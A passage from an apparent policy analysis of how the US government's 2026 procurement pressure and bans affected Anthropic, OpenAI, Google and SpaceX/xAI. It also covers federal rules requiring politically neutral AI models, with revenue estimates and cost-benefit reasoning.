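| Public-sector business, if defense contractors cut ties | More than $500 million | Annual recurring revenue expected in 2026 | Direct and spillover |
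| A partner's switch to a rival model for an FDA project | More than $100 million | Expected future sales | Spillover |
| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Combined value of the deals | Spillover |
| A paused contract | $15 million | Contract value | Spillover |
| A financial technology company's reduced contract | $5 million | Cut from $10 million | Spillover |
| Sales to all customers | "Multiple billions" of dollars | 2026 revenue | Mostly spillover |

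These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. They range from hundreds of millions to multiple billions depending on how customers interpreted the government's actions. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of Rao's declaration. It says customers who took a narrow view would stop using Claude only in their work for the Defense Department, while those who took a broad view would fear losing their federal contracts if they did any business with Anthropic. Rao expected defense contractors and other companies that depend financially on the department to be the most likely to take the broad view. In that case, Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from them.

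If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the forecast loss was at least 13 times the $150 million tied to defense contracts. Anthropic expected at least $18 billion of revenue in 2026. The defense contracts were about 0.8% of $18 billion, while a $2 billion loss would have been 11% and a $5 billion loss 28%.

The declarations should be discounted somewhat because Anthropic wrote them to win its case and Rao's largest figure depends on a guess about how many customers would take the broad view. The specific commercial deals are a firmer basis for an estimate. Even if none of them overlap, the FDA project, the disrupted talks, the paused contract and the reduced contract come to about $300 million, which is only 15% of $2 billion, and much of it was business that Anthropic had not yet won. But the executives wrote within ten days of the ban, when most customers had not had time to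 decide anything, and more than 100 corporate customers had already contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it.

The public-sector forecast also consisted mostly of future sales. Government agencies probably paid Anthropic less than $46 million in 2025, so the forecast $500 million in annual recurring revenue would have been more than ten times that, though it may also have included sales through contractors. Ramasamy said that public-sector run-rate revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026 and that Anthropic projected multiple billions of dollars over the next five years. Most of this projected revenue belongs in G in the inequality.

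Rao also feared losing investors. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from them to pay for computing, and had taken in just over $5 billion in revenue in its history. Losing customers might deter investors, and trouble raising money might then drive away more customers. One investor told Rao that the Defense Department had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude, which could frighten those customers even without a formal ban.

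Other companies had their own reasons to want the ban lifted. Microsoft, which sells to the military and does business with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a restraining order (Microsoft 2026). Trade associations told the court that their members were ending contracts and rebuilding products to remove Claude. A broad ban therefore hurts suppliers that the government still wants to buy from. This gives officials a reason to narrow it, which lowers p.

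### Revenue after the ban

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose almost sixfold after February, to about $81 billion at the end of October. The company earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice what it had expected for the whole year. Despite fears that investors would retreat, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in late May, more than the roughly $60 billion it had raised in total up to March.

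These results make it very unlikely that the dispute crippled Anthropic, but they don't show that the threat was harmless, partly because the broadest version of the ban was in force for only 27 days before Lin blocked it. The government said in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin replied that this was because her injunction had restored the situation that existed before the ban. According to Clearinghouse's summary, however, the Defense Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation.

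The market was also growing so fast that a large loss could go unnoticed in Anthropic's total revenue. Between February and October, Anthropic's run rate grew by an average of about 24.5% a month. If it had grown by 25.5% a month without the dispute, it would have reached about $86 billion, or $5 billion more than it did. Nobody can measure a one-percentage-point difference in the monthly growth of a company like this, but that difference would be enough to make Rao's forecast of a multibillion-dollar effect look reasonable.

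OpenAI offers a rough comparison, since it gained defense business as Anthropic lost it. OpenAI's estimated run rate doubled between early 2026 and October, while Anthropic's grew almost sixfold. Growing demand for Claude more than made up for any revenue Anthropic lost to the ban. But the comparison can't isolate the ban's effect, because the two companies sell different products to different mixes of customers.

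A shortage of computing power probably also reduced Anthropic's losses. Particle News reported around the beginning of June that rapid customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply. Anthropic could therefore have sold a departing customer's capacity to a waiting one. The same ban would cost Anthropic much more in a slump, when the capacity would sit idle.

Anthropic still treated the dispute as a serious risk in October, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned in its preliminary prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra contractual protections. Deccan Chronicle notes that companies routinely include warnings about government policy, and Anthropic's list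 of risks ran to about 94 pages, so the warning is weak evidence of the size of the loss. Some of the harm may not show up in revenue figures, though, because a customer who stays but insists on an easier exit makes future revenue less certain.

### How long the Defense Department took to replace Claude

In early March, the Defense Department's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline in early September.

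By mid-June, about 108 days after the ban, the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to a statement reported by Fortune (2026). At that pace, it would have finished in early August, but the last third probably took longer because officials tend to move the easiest systems first. It is unclear whether the department met its deadline. The two-thirds figure is also a count of workflows, so an office chatbot counts as much as a system for planning operations. The department also had a reason to make the switch sound easy, because it was still defending its decision in court.

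After the designation, Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep supplying models to the military during the transition, according to daily.dev. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. An immediate cutoff would have disrupted the department much more, so Anthropic's cooperation made it easier for the government to carry out its threat to drop the company.

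In its June statement, the department said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". Buying from several suppliers, as HHS also plans to do, should make the next threat to drop any one of them more believable, but it should also leave each supplier with less to lose.

The government's need for the best models also gives developers leverage, because a developer can expect exceptions to a ban if it has something that no rival can supply. On April 7 Anthropic announced a program to use its new Mythos model for cybersecurity defense. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic product seven weeks after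 a ban that was supposed to be permanent.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic kept both of its limits. It had made its main concession earlier, agreeing to drop most of its other restrictions during the talks about GenAI.mil. At that stage the department was offering access to a large group of users, and Anthropic considered the restrictions it gave up less important. Ordinary bargaining over future sales therefore changed the contract terms more than the threat of a designation did.

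Michael said Anthropic's leaders also offered some flexibility on the two limits, telling him in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. Anthropic may have seen the arrangement as a compromise, but it became part of the government's case against the company.

After the designation, Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked message to employees in which he had called some statements by OpenAI and the department "straight up lies". Anthropic gave up very little by apologizing, and the dispute continued.

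The two sides negotiated over contract language, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that the department asked Anthropic to train Claude differently or delay a release. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The dispute may have made Anthropic more eager to help, but the company might have done the same anyway for a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities.

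Anthropic also revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same weeks as the dispute. The policy covers the safeguards that increasingly capable models need, whereas the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the department's threat caused the revision, and competition with other developers could also explain it.

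Anthropic could have deleted two prohibitions from a contract with almost no engineering work or delay in sales. It resisted, telling the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company and contradict its values. It may also have worried about losing employees or customers who shared those values.

The executives' estimates give a rough idea of how much these considerations were worth to Anthropic. A $2 billion loss of revenue at an 85% margin would reduce profit by $1.7 billion. If Anthropic thought there was a 50% chance of losing that much, its refusal implies that it put K above $850 million. K could have been much lower if Anthropic expected Hegseth to back down or a court to step in.

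K would probably be far lower for a safety condition that fitted Anthropic's own aims, such as the government testing that Anthropic already allows voluntarily. For a developer with no objection to the military's terms, K could be low for accepting "all lawful uses" and high for a long test before each release.

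## OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which kept their defense business

While Anthropic fought its exclusion in court, its main rivals accepted the contract wording it had refused. xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI signed a similar agreement on February 27, hours after President Trump's ban on Anthropic, and Google followed on April 27. On May 1 the Defense Department announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle later that day. The announcements left out how much, if anything, the department would pay, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

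All three developers had far more at stake than their $200 million prototype awards. OpenAI depends on consumers who might object to military work. Google also sells cloud computing to federal agencies, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches satellites and astronauts for them.

### OpenAI's agreement

The day after signing, OpenAI explained its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which rules out three uses of its models: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language OpenAI published is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

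Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the department decides what is appropriate. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen the limits.

OpenAI puts more weight on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It says other developers have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI therefore claims its agreement protects against misuse better than Anthropic's did. Outsiders can't check this claim because neither company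 has published its full contract.

On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) reported that the additions followed widespread criticism of OpenAI for releasing only snippets of the deal. Public pressure therefore led the department to accept tighter terms within days, even though it had just banned Anthropic for insisting on limits.

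But the department may not have given up much. OpenAI says the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and the new wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" monitoring. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow incidental surveillance, which can happen when analysts search large commercial datasets for something else.

OpenAI said it signed because the US military needs strong AI models now that potential adversaries are adopting them, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the department and AI developers. It gave no financial reason. It asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply-chain risk designation. OpenAI had previously stayed out of classified work because it thought its safeguards weren't ready.

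These reasons are plausible, but OpenAI also stood to take over a competitor's business. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

### Whether the department changed OpenAI's models

The clearest sign that the department wanted different model behavior comes from a disputed version of its contract with OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes this version, which The Intercept obtained through a public records lawsuit. It called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to a contract revision with the same version number.

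OpenAI says the Defense Department proposed the refusal clause and OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Defense Department says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. The February 27 agreement still has a section on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all of the section's text.

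OpenAI may therefore have adapted models for military work without agreeing to minimal refusals. It says it does not supply models without safety training and would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security tasks. Both statements are consistent with a military version that refuses less often than the public one.

Some tailoring was planned from the start. The 2025 agreements with all four developers mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The department could also give the companies test data and briefings to guide what they developed and released. But adapting a model for one customer costs much less than changing how the company trains the models it sells to everyone. The published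 terms don't require OpenAI to change how it trains those models or to delay a public release.

### What the backlash cost OpenAI

Many ChatGPT users reacted angrily. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use:

| ChatGPT in the United States | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls on February 28 | Up 295% | The day before |
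| Average daily uninstalls, February 28 to March 3 | Up 200% | The previous 30 days |
| Downloads on February 28 | Down 13% | The day before |
| One-star reviews on February 28 | Up 775% | The day before |
| Daily users on March 1 | Down 2% | The previous week |
| Website visits on March 1 | Down 17% | The previous week |

The uninstall figures look dramatic because few people delete the app on a normal day. The number of daily users is a better measure of lost business. It barely fell, and worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on March 2. The weekly comparisons may also exaggerate the effect, since March 1 was a Sunday and the baseline date, February 23, was a Monday.

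*'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million people had taken action. The organizers later raised their claim to 2.5 million. Both totals include people who only shared messages about the boycott. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so even 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of them.

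To compare the boycott with the contract, suppose each lost subscriber would have paid $20 a month for a year. The number of lost subscribers that would cancel out the yearly value of OpenAI's 2025 award at its ceiling is

$100 million ÷ ($20 × 12) ≈ 417,000

That is 17% of the 2.5 million people the organizers counted. If one in ten of those 2.5 million canceled for a year, OpenAI would lose $60 million in revenue. If all of them did, it would lose $600 million, or 2.4% of its rumored run rate in early 2026.

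Payment data suggest that the actual loss was toward the low end. An analysis of card transactions by about 28 million US consumers found that OpenAI was still gaining paid subscribers rapidly after the deal, according to TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Gains Momentum Amid Feud with DOD*. OpenAI might have gained more without the deal, but the boycott did not reverse its growth.

OpenAI may also have missed customers it would have won by refusing. The number of US consumers paying for Claude grew about 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The dispute probably explains only part of that growth, because Claude was already attracting record numbers of paying users in January and February, and the dispute became front-page news only in late February.

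Corporate customers matter more to revenue, but the evidence about them is even weaker. Digiday cites purchasing data from the payments company Ramp showing that 56% of organizations paying for generative AI used Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29% a year earlier, but most of that year came before OpenAI's deal.

OpenAI probably lost more from the backlash than the $2 million the department had obligated on its 2025 award by the end of March. Losing about 8,300 subscribers for a year would cost it that much. The loss was probably smaller than the $100 million a year the award could have paid at its ceiling, though nobody has measured it directly.

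In the inequality, a backlash against accepting is part of K, the compliance cost. OpenAI was weighing that backlash against the contract, future defense sales, and the harm it might suffer if the department turned on it too. Even a 5% chance of losing $2 billion in revenue, the low end of what Anthropic's executives feared, has an expected cost of $100 million.

Some OpenAI employees also objected publicly, and at least one senior employee resigned. A developer that competes for a small number of researchers could lose more from a few departures than from thousands of canceled subscriptions, but there is no public estimate of what any departures cost OpenAI.

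### Google's return to military work

Google's employees once had enough influence to end a defense contract. In 2018 the company was helping the Defense Department analyze drone footage under Project Maven. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles ruling out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

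Google removed those pledges in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on AI that supports national security. The change came five months before Google's $200 million award and a year before the ban on Anthropic, so fear of a similar ban can't explain it, though the prospect of more defense sales might.

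Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that by March 2026 Google was bringing Gemini agents to the department's three million workers on unclassified networks. On April 27 Google amended its existing contract to cover classified work, hours after more than 560 employees published a letter urging its chief executive to refuse. The letter later drew about a thousand signatures. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize.

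The amendment allows "any lawful government purpose". It says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not legally bind the department. Google also cannot veto particular uses.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, also reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards, but Bullock cautions that OpenAI has published less of its contract, so undisclosed terms could weaken its assurances.

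A safety filter can be a separate program that screens requests and answers, so changing it does not necessarily require retraining the model. Google could adjust the filter for the military and leave Gemini unchanged for other customers. Google's agreement changed the permitted uses and possibly how the military version behaves, but no published term affects Google's general training or release dates.

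In its brief public explanation, Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Nolan adds that the company could cite the legal and business risks of refusing, which Anthropic's exclusion had made obvious. Google also benefited from being among the later companies to sign, because OpenAI had already absorbed much of the public anger. One Google researcher complained that some colleagues had not heard about the company's deal.

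Google has still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports, but the department signed the classified agreement two months later. Declining to compete for a project seems much less risky than refusing a term the department wants in every contract.

### Google's federal cloud business

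Google sells the government much more than Gemini. In December 2022 the Defense Department chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a set of cloud contracts with a combined ceiling of $9 billion through 2028. The companies compete for individual orders, so none has a guaranteed share. If the full amount were spent and split equally, Google would receive $2.25 billion over about five and a half years. That is roughly $410 million a year, about four times what its AI award would pay annually at its ceiling. Google also sells cloud services and office software to civilian agencies.

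A dispute over Gemini could put all of Google's military business at risk, because a designation like Anthropic's could cover the storage and computing it sells as well as its models. Google would also be easier to replace than a supplier with no competitors, because the department already has contracts with three other cloud companies.

Yet federal cloud sales are a small share of Google's revenue too. Google Cloud took in about $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its 103% growth over the following year implies about $31 billion a quarter, or $123 billion annualized.

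| Federal sales | Yearly amount | Share of $123 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI award at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.08% |
| An equal quarter of the military cloud ceiling | $410 million | 0.33% |
| Both | $510 million | 0.41% |
| Sales needed for a 5% share | $6.2 billion | 5% |

The actual federal share could be higher, because the table leaves out civilian agencies and intelligence work, or lower, because agencies don't have to spend up to the ceilings. Alphabet does not publish a separate figure for its federal cloud revenue. A threat to its federal cloud business as well as its AI award would be several times larger than a threat to the award alone, but the direct loss would still be minor for a company whose main business is advertising.

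Google is more likely to be avoiding a fight because one could hurt its business with other customers. Banks, hospitals and defense contractors that run their systems on Google Cloud might hesitate to keep using it if the government declared the company a security risk. Moving those systems to another provider takes much longer than switching chatbots, so most customers would probably wait for the courts before leaving. New customers could choose another provider immediately.

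### xAI's agreement

Less is known about xAI's terms than about the other two companies' terms. Warren asks in her letter how the language xAI accepted in February differs from that in the May agreements, which allow "lawful operational use". The department had not published any of the contracts in full. xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract, so its reasons for accepting the terms are harder to judge. It may have had no objection to them, in which case accepting them required almost no compromise.

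| Developer | Date in 2026 | Permitted uses | Safeguards and model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February | All lawful uses | No terms published |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI says it controls the safeguards; terms on refining military models are redacted |
| Google | April 27 | Any lawful government purpose, with nonbinding language on the same two subjects | Google must help adjust safety filters when the government asks |

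None of the published terms requires a safety test before a public release. The terms are evidence that a buyer can get developers to permit more uses, which takes little engineering time and delays nothing. Developers would find it harder to accept a condition that slowed a release.

### SpaceX's dependence on federal customers

The government is a much larger customer for SpaceX than for the other two developers' parent companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026) takes the federal share of revenue from the prospectus that SpaceX filed in May 2026:

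| Year | Federal share of SpaceX's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 25.2% |
| 2024 | 24.2% |
| 2025 | 20.9% |

SpaceX had revenue of $18.674 billion in 2025, including xAI and the social network X, and about $3.9 billion of it came from federal customers. Most of that federal revenue had little to do with Grok. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) identifies the main federal buyers as NASA, the Defense Department, GSA and intelligence agencies, which buy launches, spacecraft development and satellite deployment as well as AI products.

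Grok's direct federal sales are tiny compared with SpaceX's other federal business. Civilian agencies pay $0.42 for Grok, and xAI's defense award could bring in at most $100 million a year. SpaceX's federal revenue in 2025 was 39 times that amount. The government could therefore threaten a far larger loss by tying SpaceX's other contracts to a condition on Grok than by canceling Grok alone.

SpaceX's AI business has probably grown much faster than its federal sales. The AI segment's revenue was $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a third of the company's $7.81 billion total. In the third quarter it was $7.56 billion out of $14.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). If federal revenue stayed at its 2025 pace of about $980 million a quarter, its share of the total fell to 12.5% in the second quarter and 6.7% in the third. Even at double that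 pace, federal revenue would have been 13% of the third-quarter total.

### Computing rented to Anthropic

Much of the AI segment's revenue comes from renting computers to other developers, so the segment's total is a poor measure of what Grok earns. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. Three months at that rate would come to $3.75 billion, more than the whole segment earned in the second quarter, so SpaceX can't have booked three full months by then.

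The company's accounts support a smaller figure. SiliconANGLE reports that new cloud services agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's second-quarter revenue. A buyer identified only as "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $1.52 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that this buyer was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic supplied about 60% of the AI segment's revenue. Everything in the segment outside the new agreements, including Grok and X, brought in less than $1 billion.

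At the full rate, Anthropic would have accounted for about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. The other half included computing rented to Google and sales from the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. SpaceX does not publish Grok's revenue separately, but it is clearly much less than the total AI revenue the company reports.

| SpaceX revenue in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
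|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $7.81 billion | $14.6 billion |
| AI segment | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Anthropic's rent | About $1.52 billion, inferred | $3.75 billion if paid at the full rate |
| Federal customers | $0.98 billion if unchanged from 2025 | $0.98 billion if unchanged from 2025 |

At the full rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX almost as much in one quarter as all federal agencies paid it in 2025. But this rent may be less secure than the length of the deal suggests. Three years of payments would total about $45 billion, while the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carry only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, possibly because either side can end the deal early.

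SpaceX's sales to Anthropic also suggest that a large enough commercial deal can outweigh a contractor's fear of offending the Defense Department. SpaceX is one of the government's most important contractors. By the time it began earning large sums from Anthropic, a court had blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The deal does not show that contractors felt safe using Claude, because SpaceX was selling to Anthropic rather than putting Claude into military systems.

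A new attempt at a broad ban on Anthropic would now also hurt SpaceX, the parent company of another frontier developer that the military relies on. If the government forced SpaceX to stop renting to Anthropic, SpaceX could lose up to $15 billion a year unless it found another tenant.

### The leverage that rocket contracts give over Grok

Suppose the government delayed a new version of Grok by two weeks, and threatened all of SpaceX's federal contracts if it refused. Assume that 10% of the AI segment's revenue outside the new cloud agreements depends on the release. That revenue was about $0.96 billion in the second quarter, or $3.84 billion annualized, so the delay would defer

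$3.84 billion × 10% × 2/52 ≈ $14.8 million

At a 50% margin, K would be about $7.4 million. If SpaceX made a 20% margin on $3.9 billion of federal sales, losing them would reduce its profit by $780 million a year. SpaceX should accept the delay if it thinks there is even a 1% chance that the government will carry out the threat. On these assumptions, no other frontier developer would be as exposed to a federal buyer.

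But SpaceX could reasonably put the chance below 1%, because the government would have trouble launching satellites and astronauts without it. Warren noted in an earlier letter about Musk's contracts that SpaceX's Dragon capsule was the only American vessel able to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. NASA's contract for those flights and for cargo was worth about $5 billion. Canceling it over a chatbot would interrupt a program unrelated to AI.

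### The 2025 threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts

President Trump made such a threat during his public quarrel with Musk, writing on June 5, 2025, that canceling Musk's government contracts would be the easiest way to save federal money. The White House then told the Defense Department and NASA to collect details of SpaceX's contracts, which were worth about $22 billion, Reuters reported. GSA helped coordinate the review. It asked agencies to fill out scorecards on the contracts, and officials wanted to know whether competitors could do the same work for less, according to Futurism.

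The review found that most of the contracts were too important to cancel. The Wall Street Journal reported the result in July, and according to Semafor's summary, *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), both NASA and the Defense Department considered the contracts essential. On July 14, less than six weeks after Trump's threat, the Defense Department gave xAI a separate award.

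The episode is only indirect evidence about Grok, because the quarrel was over a budget bill and the government did not ask Musk to change a model. But it shows that officials looked for ways to carry out a threat against SpaceX and found few. Anthropic was far easier to drop. The military moved most of its AI workflows to other models within months, while building a new spacecraft that can carry astronauts takes years.

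The government could more believably threaten to withhold new work. Reuters reported that defense officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile defense system. Reducing that role would not halt any existing program, and a competitor could bid for the work. In the inequality, the government would be threatening G, future federal sales, but not most of F.

SpaceX warns in its prospectus that a worse relationship with the Trump administration could hurt its federal business, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). It also warns that being seen as close to the US government or military could put off foreign governments and commercial customers.

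SpaceX also warns in its prospectus that it might prioritize its plan for data centers in orbit over new government work, Semafor reports. If it did, a threat to withhold that work would be less effective. The government can reduce its dependence on SpaceX by paying competitors to develop rockets and spacecraft. But until they can take over essential flights, the government's best chance of using SpaceX's other contracts to influence Grok is with work it has not yet awarded.

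## Federal purchasing rules on political neutrality in AI models

The defense agreements mostly settled what the military may do with a model, but another federal rule covers how models answer questions. Since December 2025, agencies buying large language models (LLMs) have had to ask sellers for evidence that the models are truthful and politically neutral. This requirement is the closest existing example of a purchasing condition on model behavior, and developers could meet most of it with documents they had already written.

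### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only LLMs developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma.

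Trump limited the order to purchasing and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. He also let sellers satisfy the neutrality principle simply by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question), its specifications, its test results or similar documents. A developer could apparently sell the government a model with a political slant as long as it disclosed the slant. Disclosure doesn't satisfy the order's truthfulness principle, though Trump told the White House budget office, OMB, to allow for technical limitations.

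The order also requires a penalty clause in contracts. If a seller breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller the cost of removing the product.

### What agencies must ask for

OMB had until November 20 to turn the order into guidance and finished three weeks late, on December 11. In OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as memorandum M-26-04, every new request for bids on an LLM must ask for four things:

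- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the product;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report biased answers, which can be a general email inbox.

If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, including training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made for foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests. An agency can therefore buy a model without seeing bias test results, although the headline of the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* suggested that all vendors would have to measure their models' political bias.

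Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They should add the neutrality requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. OMB also tells agencies to label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label could increase a seller's legal risk from a false statement about neutrality, because liability under the False Claims Act depends on whether the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay.

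In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too. It remains in force until December 11, 2027, unless OMB changes that date.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA wrote its own clause for the AI contracts it manages, and the neutrality requirement changed a lot between drafts. The March 2026 version is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March and June versions, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final one.

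| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | "Ensure" truthfulness and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| Ideological judgments | Banned, with DEI as an example | Banned, including through training data, fine-tuning and system prompts | Ban removed |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
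| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft also gave the government a license to use a model for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on the seller's own policies, much like the Defense Department's demand to Anthropic. But GSA said the ban on refusals did not require sellers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. GSA dropped both the license and the ban in June. Under the June draft, sellers would also get written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

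The stricter neutrality duty met strong resistance. GSA received more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, objected that contractors generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. Many contractors resell or build on models that another company trained. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and some companies warned that they might have to pursue government contracts outside GSA.

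GSA then softened the requirement. Under the final clause, sellers must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause covers training, but it doesn't require sellers to guarantee any particular result.

Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Sellers must still hand over related documents and testing methods on request. The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, but that the shorter version leaves them less room to do so.

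Sellers must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. They have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakens a model's safety guardrails.

The financial penalty can be tiny. If an agency ordered only Grok at $0.42, a quarter of the order would be about ten cents. On a $20 million order it could reach $5 million. For a developer with yearly federal sales F and profit margin m, the most it could lose directly in the first year is

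mF + 0.25F = (m + 0.25)F

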